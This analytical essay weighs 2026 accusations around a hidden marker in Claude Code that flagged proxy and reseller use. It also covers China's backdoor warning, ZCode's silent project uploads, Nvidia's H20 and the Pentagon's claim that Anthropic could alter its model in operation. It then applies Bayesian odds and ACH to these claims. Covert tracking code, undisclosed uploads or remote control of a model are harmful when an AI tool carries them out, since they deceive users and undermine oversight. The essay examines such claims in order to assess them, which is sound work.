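The NVDB warned users about a week after Anthropic removed the marker, and told them to upgrade to a version without the code. The timing isn't suspicious, because publishers of security warnings often wait for a fix, and anyone still running an old version needed to know. The NVDB said its own monitoring had detected the problem, but CNMO traces the affair to a developer's Reddit post. Unless the NVDB found the marker separately, its warning repeats the developers' finding and shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

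Anthropic replied that the people Beijing was telling to uninstall Claude Code were not supposed to be using it (Chow, 2026, *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks*). This is consistent with the company's long-standing policy, but it does not address the complaint that the tool had hidden something. Anthropic also shipped the code to customers in countries where it does allow access.

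Two days later, Global Times' *Beware the 'Trojan horse' lurking in the era of AI* (2026) asked why Anthropic had used obfuscated code if it only wanted to prevent abuse. The question is fair, though the need to hide the signal from dishonest resellers partly answers it. The editorial also compared the tool to a repairman who searches a customer's documents and passes the contents to accomplices. Nothing in the published code resembles that, because the marker's function read only two settings and no documents.

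The editorial then recommended Chinese models, saying observers had described Z.ai's GLM-5.2 as comparable to Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at about a fifth of the cost. It concluded that a country needs to control its whole hardware and software supply chain. A newspaper with that view could have reached the same conclusion from almost any flaw in an American tool.

Other Chinese state media were more careful. In a brief report the same day, China's state broadcaster described a mechanism for identifying Chinese users that sent back their region and information about their proxy. The broadcaster mentioned a security risk but did not use the word "backdoor" or claim that the tool sent identity identifiers. Its description was closer to what the code did than the NVDB's was.

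### What each side stood to gain or lose

Anthropic wanted help from Washington that would be easier to grant if Chinese labs were believed to be stealing from American ones. According to the risk-analysis company RANE (2026), Anthropic used its letter to ask Congress to restrict China's access to advanced computing power. It also wanted clearer antitrust rules so that American labs could share information about distillation. Belanger adds that Anthropic and OpenAI want the US government to treat distillation attacks as theft of intellectual property.

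The company was also heading for a stock-market listing, and Osmonbekov (2026), writing in Fortune, tied the dispute with Alibaba to whether a leading AI company can defend its advantage. The listing gave the company reasons both for and against making the accusation. Investors may sympathise with a victim of copying, but they may also worry about a product that a rival can copy through fake accounts.

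Disclosing the marker risked damaging Anthropic's reputation with customers who let its tool read their files. Evidence that the company secretly sorted its own users was especially awkward because it had publicly refused to let the US government use Claude to surveil Americans.

China's industry ministry has a duty to protect users, but also a policy of reducing dependence on foreign technology. *Beyond Claude Code* (Chang, 2026) quotes Cai Peng, a Beijing cybersecurity lawyer, who expected more Chinese companies to abandon foreign AI tools because of security fears and a "strategic imperative" of self-reliance. *China's coding tools gain as Claude Code is flagged* (Stan, 2026) lists the likely winners as ByteDance's Trae, Alibaba's Qoder, Tencent's CodeBuddy, and Z.ai's CodeGeeX and ZCode.

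These forecasts don't show that Chinese vendors prompted the warning, because analysts would have predicted the same shift even if the warning had been disinterested. The NVDB also risked embarrassment by naming an exact range of versions, because anyone with those files could have shown that the marker wasn't there if the claim was false.

Many Chinese programmers had the opposite interest from their government. The WIRED article *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* describes engineers who prefer Claude for writing code and buy accounts through online shops or Telegram. Some use "transfer stations", businesses that buy access abroad and resell it inside China. These businesses lose money if Anthropic can identify their traffic, so they gain when somebody exposes the method. That could give a person a reason to look for the marker and publicise it, but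 it wouldn't explain how the marker got into a file that Anthropic had signed.

Independent researchers gain readers, a reputation and sometimes work. This gives them a reason to use dramatic words such as "spyware", but their reputation suffers when others demonstrate their mistakes. cereblab and wetlink both publicly corrected their claims about Grok Build. A pseudonymous researcher has less to lose from a mistake, but this matters little if they publish a test that others can run.

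Security companies profit when customers are worried, and some have a more direct stake. Hirundo sells altered versions of the Chinese models it criticised, and Booz Allen advises the government it urged to stop using such models. Z.ai invited NSFOCUS to check its storage, so NSFOCUS had a reason to keep that client satisfied. These interests are a reason to give less weight to the companies' unsupported opinions, and to look harder for tests they chose not to run or publish.

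Customers can also gain from being believed. Taiyuan Chengming, which sent Z.ai a letter listing demands over ZCode, reserved the right to claim compensation. Huxiu found that Chengming was registered only on 20 April 2026, five months before the letter. Caixin's *智谱被指未经用户允许上传数据 随后致歉并开源ZCode* (2026) reports that Z.ai's side called the company's allegations untrue. Chengming then told 吕 that it was discussing a solution with Z.ai, respected its products and supported Chinese AI.

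A claimant has reasons to exaggerate at first and to be polite once negotiations start, so Chengming's letter and its later courtesy are both weak evidence of what ZCode uploaded. Chengming's age doesn't help much either, since a company can lose its source code in its first year. The main findings about ZCode don't depend on Chengming, because ferstar published them before Chengming complained.

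### Testing the accusers for consistency

Checking whether an accuser holds its friends to the same standard can reveal bias. The NVDB complained that Claude Code sent sensitive information away without consent, but that complaint fits ZCode's handling of whole projects better than it fits Claude Code's three-bit marker. An even-handed regulator would therefore have warned about ZCode at least as strongly.

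吕's long account of 21 September describes Z.ai's apology, the two outside checks and the customer's complaint, but mentions no warning from the NVDB or any other regulator. The account came only three days after ferstar's post, and the NVDB took eight days to warn about Claude Code after developers exposed it. The NVDB could have acted later, so the lack of a warning by then is only weak evidence of a double standard.

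There could also be an innocent reason for treating the two companies differently. A Chinese ministry can summon Z.ai or order it to change its product, but it has little direct power over Anthropic and may have no better option than a public warning. One of the bodies that checked ZCode's storage belongs to the same ministry as the NVDB, but it did so at Z.ai's invitation, after the repair. If Z.ai's repair made a public warning unnecessary, Anthropic's removal of the marker should have too, since it came before the NVDB's warning.

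Chinese coverage of ZCode was mixed. *智谱回应AI编程工具ZCode隐私争议* (宋, 2026), a report for the state-owned China News Service, set out users' claims that ZCode had silently uploaded their data, including histories that might contain keys. Two days later, China Daily's *Zhipu AI ramps up efforts for data privacy* (2026) presented the company's planned option to keep no customer data as "one of the strictest data privacy arrangements" from a major Chinese provider. This contrasts sharply with "Trojan horse", though one article was an editorial and the other business news, and they appeared in different newspapers.

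吕 did better than either by treating ZCode, xAI's Grok Build, GitHub's Copilot and the American code editor Cursor as parts of one problem. This makes the article's criticism of both Chinese and American companies more credible.

For American officials, the fairest comparison is between Grok Build, which is American, and ZCode, which is Chinese, because users had much the same complaint about both. An official who wants to ban ZCode because of its uploads should be able to explain why Grok Build is different. There might be a legitimate reason, such as a difference in what each government can demand from its vendors, but the uploads alone wouldn't justify treating the tools differently.

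American statements about Chinese AI have mostly concerned models, so they are hard to compare with the NVDB's warning about a client. But the House Homeland Security Committee fails the consistency test when it singles out Chinese models for a weakness that all models share. CAISI does better on that test, since it has published some results that favour a Chinese model.

### China's questions about Nvidia's H20

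On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia over alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chip. The accusation came without a technical finding. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits, and about two weeks before the summons it had said that the US government would let it resume sales.

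The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for advanced chips to include location tracking, and said American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. It asked Nvidia to explain the risks and hand over supporting documents, but in its announcement it didn't identify a suspect component or describe a test.

Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. In a blog post on 5 August, its chief security officer, David Reber, also said the chips had no kill switches or spyware, and argued that building in such controls would help hackers.

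Both sides would probably have said what they did whatever the chip contained. Nvidia stood to lose a large market, and China wanted its companies to buy domestic chips and was negotiating with Washington over trade. Nvidia's denial is somewhat more informative than the regulator's question because it was specific enough to disprove. If a laboratory found a kill switch, it would prove the company wrong and frighten its customers everywhere.

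The lawmakers' proposals are weak evidence against the allegation. Members of Congress would have less reason to demand tracking in future chips if Nvidia's chips already had it, although they might not know about a secret feature. Some American politicians did want such a feature, which is a reasonable ground for asking Nvidia about it. But the regulator gave no stronger grounds for the allegation in its announcement, whereas the NVDB named versions of Claude Code that anyone could examine.

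### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

In 2026 the US government made its own claim about hidden control, against Anthropic. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. At the end of February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, and the department formally did so in March. The law behind the designation targets adversaries who might sabotage a system or slip unwanted functions into it.

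In court, the government argued that Anthropic might disable its model or change how it behaved during a military operation if the company thought the military was crossing one of its red lines. Anthropic answered that it had no backdoor or remote kill switch in the systems the military was running, and that the government was punishing it for its views.

The history of the dispute favours Anthropic on the question of motive. The military had been using Claude on classified networks, and the designation followed a quarrel over contract terms rather than a discovery in the software. Officials had also threatened to force Anthropic to supply the model under the Defense Production Act, an emergency law. It is hard for them to argue that the model is too dangerous to buy when they considered it important enough to compel its supply.

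In late March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the designation, finding that it was probably unlawful retaliation. In April, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation under a different law while it considered the case. The appeals court asked both sides to explain whether, and how, Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them. Engineers can investigate that question by examining who controls the updates and what connections the installed system allows, but a court could decide the lawsuit on free speech or procurement grounds without answering it.

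The government clashed with Anthropic again in June, when it imposed sweeping restrictions on the company's newest models. House members from both parties demanded an explanation and asked whether other companies should expect similar treatment, according to Duncan (2026) in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions*.

These conflicts make it harder to assume that Anthropic added the Claude Code marker on Washington's behalf. They don't rule it out, because a company can fight its government over one matter and cooperate on another. Anthropic asked senators for help against Chinese labs in a letter dated 10 June, two days before the government restricted its models.

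### When silence is telling

Vendors often refuse to publish records that could settle a dispute. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why silence can count against someone who has evidence they could show.

Suppose 100 vendors promise to delete their customers' uploads, but the share they actually delete ranges evenly from almost nothing to 100%. Each can easily publish logs that prove its share. If nobody publishes, customers will assume an average of about 50%. Vendors above 50% will then publish, because customers are underestimating them. Customers will now assume that the remaining vendors delete about 25% on average, so those above 25% will publish too. This continues until only the worst vendors have any reason to stay silent.

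The argument works only if customers know that the vendor has the records, the records are hard to fake, and publishing them is little burden. Suppose publishing is as bad for a vendor as losing 10 percentage points of its customers' confidence. A vendor that deleted a share t is indifferent between publishing and staying silent when t − 10 = t ÷ 2, which gives t = 20. Vendors below 20% stay silent, and customers should expect a silent one to have deleted about 10%. If publishing is as bad as losing 40 points, every vendor below 80% stays silent and the expected share is 40%. Silence should then lower customers' estimate only slightly compared with having no information.

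Z.ai's silence on some points is moderately telling. 吕 reports that ferstar asked Z.ai whether it had physically erased the encrypted snapshots in its storage, and had received no reply by publication. But Z.ai may have needed more than three days to check its backups. The missing commit history that Stan reported is harder to interpret, because companies also remove such histories to protect employees' names or old passwords.

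A vendor can reveal more by withdrawing information than by never giving it. According to DoNews, ZCode's release notes for 16 September mentioned improved memory use for repository snapshot uploads, and the line disappeared after the scandal became public. The deletion looks like an attempt to limit embarrassment. But the original line slightly favours Z.ai, because a team trying to keep the uploads secret would be unlikely to mention them there.

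Anthropic has more reason to stay silent about what its servers did with the marker, because a full explanation would help resellers avoid its newer detection methods. But it could say whether marked requests ever received different answers without revealing how it detects resellers, so its silence on that point is harder to excuse.

For governments, the main drawback of publishing evidence is often that it reveals secrets. In a hypothetical set of 100 true and 100 false accusations, secrecy rules prevent the accusers from publishing evidence for 60 of the true ones. If every other truthful accuser publishes, 160 accusations will arrive without evidence, and 60 of them, or 37.5%, will be true. If secrecy blocks the evidence for only five of the true accusations, fewer than 5% of those without evidence will be true.

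Missing evidence should count heavily against a claim about a file or chip that the accuser could have a laboratory test. China's regulator, for example, could have had H20 chips tested without exposing a spy. Missing evidence counts for much less against a claim that officials gave a secret order, because the proof might come from an informant or an intercepted message, and publishing it could expose the source.

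### Why a government may accuse or keep quiet

A government that knows who attacked it may still choose not to say so. *Strategic Aspects of Cyberattack, Attribution, and Blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) models this choice as a game between an attacker and a victim. In the model, public blame would hurt a vulnerable attacker, but blaming one that is not vulnerable can make the victim look weak. The victim may not know which kind of attacker it faces, and the attacker may not know how much the victim knows.

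In a simplified version, the victim gains 4 points by blaming a vulnerable attacker and loses 6 by blaming one that isn't vulnerable. If p is the chance that the attacker is vulnerable, the victim gains on average from assigning blame when 4p is greater than 6(1 − p), or when p is above 60%. Even a victim that is certain who attacked it should keep quiet if it thinks there is only a 50% chance that the attacker is vulnerable.

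The model also covers accidents and third parties that try to provoke a conflict between two others. It shows why a government's silence is weak evidence that nothing happened, and why a public accusation partly reflects what the accuser expects to gain. Beijing had little to lose by blaming Anthropic, which barred users in China and had no authorised business there to withdraw. Blaming Z.ai would have hurt a Chinese company listed in Hong Kong, whose model state media had just presented as an alternative to Anthropic's.

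The game models victims deciding whether to name an attacker, so it doesn't measure how often governments invent accusations. It mainly helps explain why the number of public accusations against each country's tools is a poor estimate of how many of those tools contain backdoors or steal data.

### A motive to accuse does not make the accusation false

An interested party can still be right, but readers who notice its interests can easily dismiss anything it says. The NVDB had political reasons to criticise Claude Code, but it gave the right range of versions. Anthropic had commercial reasons to accuse Chinese labs of distillation, yet Chinese researchers also found signs of it.

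If an accuser would make the same claim whether it was true or false, the claim has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the probability that it is true. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that a tool contained a backdoor should still think so after a rival makes such a claim without evidence. Lowering the estimate to 5% because the rival is biased would mean counting the accusation as evidence of innocence.

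Interested parties are also often the most willing to pay for an investigation. A competitor may spend weeks taking apart a program that nobody else has time to examine. If it publishes the file's hash, the code and the steps for repeating its test, others can check the result without trusting the competitor.

A hostile examiner's failure to find wrongdoing can be reassuring. Antiy is a Chinese firm and was examining an American tool, so it had good reason to look for the worst. That makes its refusal to call the marker spyware more persuasive than the same statement would be from Anthropic.

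## Weighing the evidence and deciding what to do

A security manager may need to combine a developer's test, a vendor's denial and a government's accusation into one judgement to act on. Likelihood ratios help because the manager can multiply them.

### Multiplying the odds

The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false. Odds of 1 to 20 therefore mean one chance in 21, or about 4.8%. Bayes' theorem gives the rule for updating them:

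posterior odds = prior odds × ratio₁ × ratio₂ × ratio₃ …

The prior odds are what a person believes before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are what they should believe afterwards. Dividing the odds by the odds plus one turns them into a probability. Someone who starts at odds of 1 to 4 (20%) and then sees two pieces of evidence with ratios of 6 and 2 should end at odds of 1/4 × 6 × 2 = 3, or 75%.

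Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent given each explanation, meaning that someone who already knew which explanation was true would learn nothing about one piece from seeing another. For example, if two laboratories test a coding tool while the vendor's server has uploads switched off, both will find nothing, and multiplying their ratios would count one server setting twice.

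### Who wanted the marker in Claude Code

We can apply the rule to the question of whether the US government directed Anthropic to add Claude Code's hidden marker or Anthropic added it for its own purposes. The numbers below are illustrative guesses. The calculation also assumes that one of these two explanations is right, which is reasonable here because Anthropic evidently added the marker deliberately.

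The prior odds that a government ordered the hidden feature are 1 to 20. Ideally, these odds would be based on a count of hidden features in commercial software and how many of them a government ordered. Nobody has such a count, and any count would miss orders that stayed secret.

| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if the government directed the marker | Chance if Anthropic acted for itself | Likelihood ratio |
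|---|---|---|---|
| The hostname list covers resellers and Chinese technology companies | 40% | 80% | 0.5 |
| The NVDB warns of a backdoor | 90% | 80% | 1.125 |
| An Anthropic engineer gives a commercial explanation | 76% | 80% | 0.95 |

The hostname list matters most. The entries that Schmalbach decoded include the retailer JD.com, the video site Bilibili and addresses such as claude-opus.top and openclaude.me, which look like unofficial ways of reaching Claude. A company losing money to resellers would want to know about those, whereas an intelligence agency would probably care more about ministries and weapons makers. But the ratio shouldn't be much lower than 0.5, because the entry "cn" would also match many Chinese ministries. Anthropic also argued in February that foreign labs could pass copied capabilities to military and intelligence systems, and an American agency with the same worry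 might have asked for a similar list.

The other two ratios are close to 1 because the NVDB and Anthropic would probably have made the same statements either way. The result is

1/20 × 0.5 × 1.125 × 0.95 = 0.0267, or about 2.6%.

A more suspicious reader who starts with odds of 1 to 5 in favor of state direction ends at a probability of about 9.7%. A reader would have to start at about 65% to end at 50%, so this evidence can't persuade anyone who wasn't already inclined to believe in state direction.

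The three items aren't perfectly independent. The engineer replied after developers had published the hostname list, and would naturally have chosen an explanation that fitted it. This makes little difference here, because leaving out the explanation changes the result only from 2.6% to 2.7%.

Now suppose someone publishes an official order telling Anthropic to build the marker (a tasking document), and experts authenticate it. Perhaps such a document would surface in 20% of cases where the government had given an order, and a forgery good enough to pass would surface in 0.1% of cases where it hadn't. The likelihood ratio is 200. Multiplying the odds from the first result by this ratio gives 0.0267 × 200 = 5.34, or a probability of about 84%.

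Nearly all of that depends on the authentication. If a forgery would get past the experts 2% of the time, the ratio drops to 10 and the probability to 21%. The lack of a document so far is also evidence, though weak. By the same figures, its ratio is 80 ÷ 99.9, or about 0.8, which would lower the original 2.6% to 2.1%.

### Heuer's method without numbers

Many investigators dislike putting numbers on guesses. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, devised an eight-step alternative called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which he described in a 1999 chapter of the same name. Its central feature, according to a chapter from the National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, is a table with a column for each explanation and a row for each piece of evidence.

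The analyst works across each row and marks how well the evidence fits each explanation, for example from +2 (very consistent) to −2 (very inconsistent). The analyst then adds up only the negative marks, and the explanation with the fewest points against it ranks first. This is meant to stop people from collecting support for a favourite theory when the same evidence fits its rivals equally well.

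In the Claude Code case, the hostname list might get a score of −1 under state direction and no negative score under Anthropic's own purpose. The warning and the engineer's explanation fit both hypotheses. ACH therefore ranks Anthropic's own purpose first, as the calculation did. But the table doesn't include the prior odds, so the analyst can't tell from it whether the chance of state direction is 3% or 30%.

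Ignoring the positive marks can also produce the wrong ranking. An explanation with four pieces of strong support and one −2 ranks below an explanation with no support and one −1. Dhami et al. (2019) note that ACH departs from Bayes' theorem in some cases, such as when the explanations start out far from equally likely, which is usually true when a state is accused of directing the activity.

Experiments have mostly not supported Heuer's claim that ACH is "surprisingly effective". In the one that Dhami et al. analysed, 50 British intelligence analysts judged which of four tribes an imaginary person belonged to, using the size of each tribe and 12 clues. Half had just been trained in ACH and were told to use it. They were no more accurate than the others and were less likely to take into account the tribe sizes, which were the prior odds in this task. They were, however, better at judging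 which clues were useful.

The person could belong to only one tribe, so each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100%. The totals averaged 177% in the group using ACH and 154% in the other group. When the researchers adjusted everyone's answers to add up to 100%, the average error fell by 35%. An investigator can easily make the same adjustment to the probabilities of rival explanations for a suspect feature.

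Experiments on whether ACH reduces confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, have also been discouraging. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2008), by Lehner, Adelman and colleagues, found that ACH reduced the bias in people without experience of intelligence work but not in professional analysts. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues gave 191 law students a criminal case with one main suspect and let them choose six questions from a list of 24. Some students learned ACH and the rest read general information about biases. Both groups mostly chose questions that could clear the suspect, and ACH made no measurable difference. Only about a third of the students taught the method said they had used its table.

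The method may even make people overconfident. According to *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH)* on the website Product on Purpose, people who used ACH in a 2025 experiment by the psychologist Jana Otzipka became more confident in their judgements of guilt but not more accurate. Otzipka and Volbert's *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (2026) describes the empirical support for ACH as limited.

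*Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025), published in the CIA's own journal, criticises the thinking behind these techniques, objecting that Heuer and his co-author Randolph Pherson blamed failures on emotion and bias and neglected plain errors of logic. Having an AI model apply the techniques doesn't reliably help either. In *Before the Action* (2026), Zhong, Jiang and colleagues asked 15 models to propose explanations for inconclusive evidence, and found that structured techniques, including ACH, had mixed effects that depended on the model.

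Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is still a decent way to list explanations and keep a record that others can criticise. But someone who fills in the table and then jumps to a conclusion about a government has skipped the hard work of estimating how likely that explanation was before considering the evidence.

### Reports that copy one another

Suppose three news sites report that a coding tool steals source code, and a reader gives each report a likelihood ratio of 5. If the sites investigated separately, the combined ratio is 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. If two of them copied the third, the combined ratio is 5, because the copies would have appeared whether or not the original was right. With prior odds of 1 to 20, the reader should then put the probability that the tool steals code at 20%, whereas multiplying all three ratios would give 86%.

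The NVDB's warning about Claude Code spread through versions of one AFP story. CBS News carried the story on its website. ChinaTechNews then published a version credited to its own staff, but the text mentions that Anthropic hadn't responded to AFP, and the picture comes from a CBS server. Deccan Chronicle's *China Flags Alleged 'Security Backdoor' in Anthropic AI Coding Tool* (2026) credits AFP openly, and its description of Claude Code differs from a sentence in the ChinaTechNews version by one word. A hurried reader could take the three outlets for three confirmations, but none of them adds evidence about the software.

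Shared mistakes are the best sign of copying, because copyists usually repeat a mistake that two people working separately would seldom both make. If a later article attributes AFP's inaccurate phrase "Anthropic's servers" to the NVDB, its writer probably relied on AFP rather than the Chinese notice.

Matching facts are harder to interpret. Chow gave the affected versions as 2.1.91 to 2.1.196, the same range as the NVDB, and cited the NVDB as the source. If a report gives that range without a source, the writer may have copied it, but someone who carefully examined every release could also have arrived at it. A file hash or a list of the versions the writer opened suggests original work. Schmalbach, for example, named four versions and quoted code from three of them. A report with the complete range and no such details is probably second-hand.

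Small details can also show that an article is repeating someone else's test. Malwarebytes published its article about the marker on 7 July, but its sample sentence contains the date 30 June, the day of Thereallo's post. Claude Code writes the current date, so a fresh test would have shown a later one. Malwarebytes credited Thereallo, but its article shouldn't count as another test.

Writers can overstate a claim when they repeat it. Chow wrote that Anthropic had confirmed embedding hidden code "to track user locations", which overstates both what the engineer posted and what the timezone check did. A reader who saw Chow's sentence in several later articles might think Anthropic had admitted this several times, when it had not fully admitted it.

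However, a new test can still be useful evidence when the tester knows about an earlier finding. Schmalbach and Adnane Khan both examined their own copies of Claude Code. Khan, as quoted by Agentpedia, called the claims "verified true in every material particular", which suggests that he was checking somebody else's account. His result still counts for a lot, because he wouldn't have found the code if Thereallo had invented it. If a repeat test would succeed in 95% of cases where the original finding was right and 1% of cases where it was wrong, its likelihood ratio is 95, even though the tester knew where to look.

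A claim's popularity should carry almost no weight. Agentpedia reports that the leading Reddit thread on the marker received about 1,497 upvotes, but most of those voters had presumably not inspected the program.

### How much proof each action needs

A company needs less certainty to stop using a tool than to accuse the tool's maker of theft, because being wrong has different consequences in each case.

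In an invented example, a company hears that its coding tool secretly uploads whole projects, and thinks the claim has a 10% chance of being true. If the claim is true and the company does nothing, it expects to lose $2 million in trade secrets and emergency repairs. Switching to another tool costs $50,000. The company could instead spend $10,000 to run the tool on separate machines, each holding one project and no passwords, which would prevent 90% of the loss. It could also switch tools and publicly accuse the vendor. It would gain $100,000 in compensation if the accusation is right, but a lawsuit would cost it $1 million if the accusation is wrong.

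| Choice | Cost if the claim is false | Cost if the claim is true | Expected cost at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | $2,000,000 | $200,000 |
| Isolate the tool | $10,000 | $210,000 | $30,000 |
| Remove the tool | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Remove it and accuse the vendor | $1,050,000 | −$50,000 | $940,000 |

Removing the tool is better than doing nothing whenever the chance is above 2.5%. At 10%, isolating the tool is better still, but above 20% removal is the better choice. Accusing the vendor as well makes sense only above about 91%. The company can therefore remove the tool while believing that the vendor is probably innocent, but it would be foolish to accuse the vendor publicly.

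Deciding to remove a tool also depends on fewer claims than blaming a government does. A company that wants to protect its code needs to know whether the code leaves the machine, and it matters little whether a manager, a thief or a ministry wanted it. Someone who blames a government needs all five of the claims set out at the start to be true. To be 95% sure of all five, they would have to be about 99% sure of each one, given the ones before it.

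The percentages in the next table are rough judgements. They would change with the stakes, so a hospital or a defence contractor should act at lower percentages than a student would.

| Action | What to establish first | Rough confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| A user removes the tool | A specific and credible report of harmful behaviour | A few per cent |
| A company bans it | Signs of the behaviour in the version its staff use, or a vendor that won't answer questions about it | 10% to 50%, depending on how hard the tool is to replace |
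| An agency warns the public | A test on named versions that others can repeat | 90% for the behaviour |
| Someone names the vendor as responsible | An admission, or an official release together with evidence against an insider or intruder | 95% |
| A government names another state | Evidence of an order, payment or control connected with this particular behaviour | 95% for the whole chain |
| A government imposes sanctions | The same, with a legal basis and evidence that can survive a challenge | Above 95% |

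A public warning needs strong evidence of the behaviour, because thousands of people may act on it, but it doesn't need evidence of motive. The NVDB could have correctly written that certain versions of Claude Code hid information about the user's gateway and timezone in prompts, and that users should upgrade. Its advice to upgrade was sound, but its published evidence didn't support calling the marker a backdoor and a severe threat.

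Alibaba needed less evidence to justify banning the tool for its staff because it had its own coding tool to switch to. If it had claimed only that the banned tool contained an undisclosed marker, the evidence would have been sufficient.

Sanctions should come last because they also hurt people who had no part in the behaviour, and governments are slow to lift them. An official under pressure to act sooner usually has milder choices. The government can remove the tool from its own computers, or ask the vendor for its build records and access logs by a set deadline. Both steps can be undone if the vendor turns out to be innocent, and the vendor's answer may supply the missing evidence.

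### A model finding

Agentpedia separated what developers had verified about the marker from what people inferred about its purpose. This is a good start, but it groups strong inferences with wild ones. A more useful finding would state how confident we are in each claim and what evidence would change that confidence. The finding should also be dated, since new evidence can overtake it. The percentages in the following finding are judgements, and the one for state direction comes from the illustrative calculation above.

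**Finding on the hidden marker in Claude Code, 5 December 2026**

The evidence supports removing or upgrading the affected versions, warning users about them and naming Anthropic as responsible for the marker. It doesn't support calling the marker a backdoor or accusing the US government.

1. **The behaviour exists (above 99%).** Versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 could change the punctuation of the date sentence when a user chose a server other than Anthropic's. Several developers found the code in their own copies. They didn't publish tests of every release in between, so an official copy from that range with an ordinary date sentence would narrow the finding. The code of 2.1.197 would show whether the range should be longer.

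2. **Data left the machine (97%).** The client put the marker into prompts and sent those prompts to the server the user had chosen. Nobody has published a recording of this, so a capture that showed the ordinary sentence going to a listed hostname would count heavily against the claim. The marker probably also reached Anthropic through some gateways (90%). A reseller's logs or Anthropic's own could settle that.

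3. **Anthropic inserted it (above 99%).** The code came in the company's signed releases, and an engineer on the team described it as the team's experiment. Build records that traced the code to an intruder would change this, but they would also have to explain why the engineer took responsibility.

4. **Anthropic mainly wanted to detect resellers and distillation (85%).** The hostname list fits this purpose, and Anthropic had accused three of the companies concerned before it released the marker. Enforcing the ban on use in China may have been a further aim. Design documents with a different goal would lower the figure, and so would server code that gave marked users different answers.

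5. **The US government directed it (about 3%, or 10% for a reader who starts out more suspicious).** No published evidence points to an order, a payment or a meeting with officials about the marker. An authenticated tasking document could raise the figure to about 84%. More articles repeating the accusation should not raise it at all.
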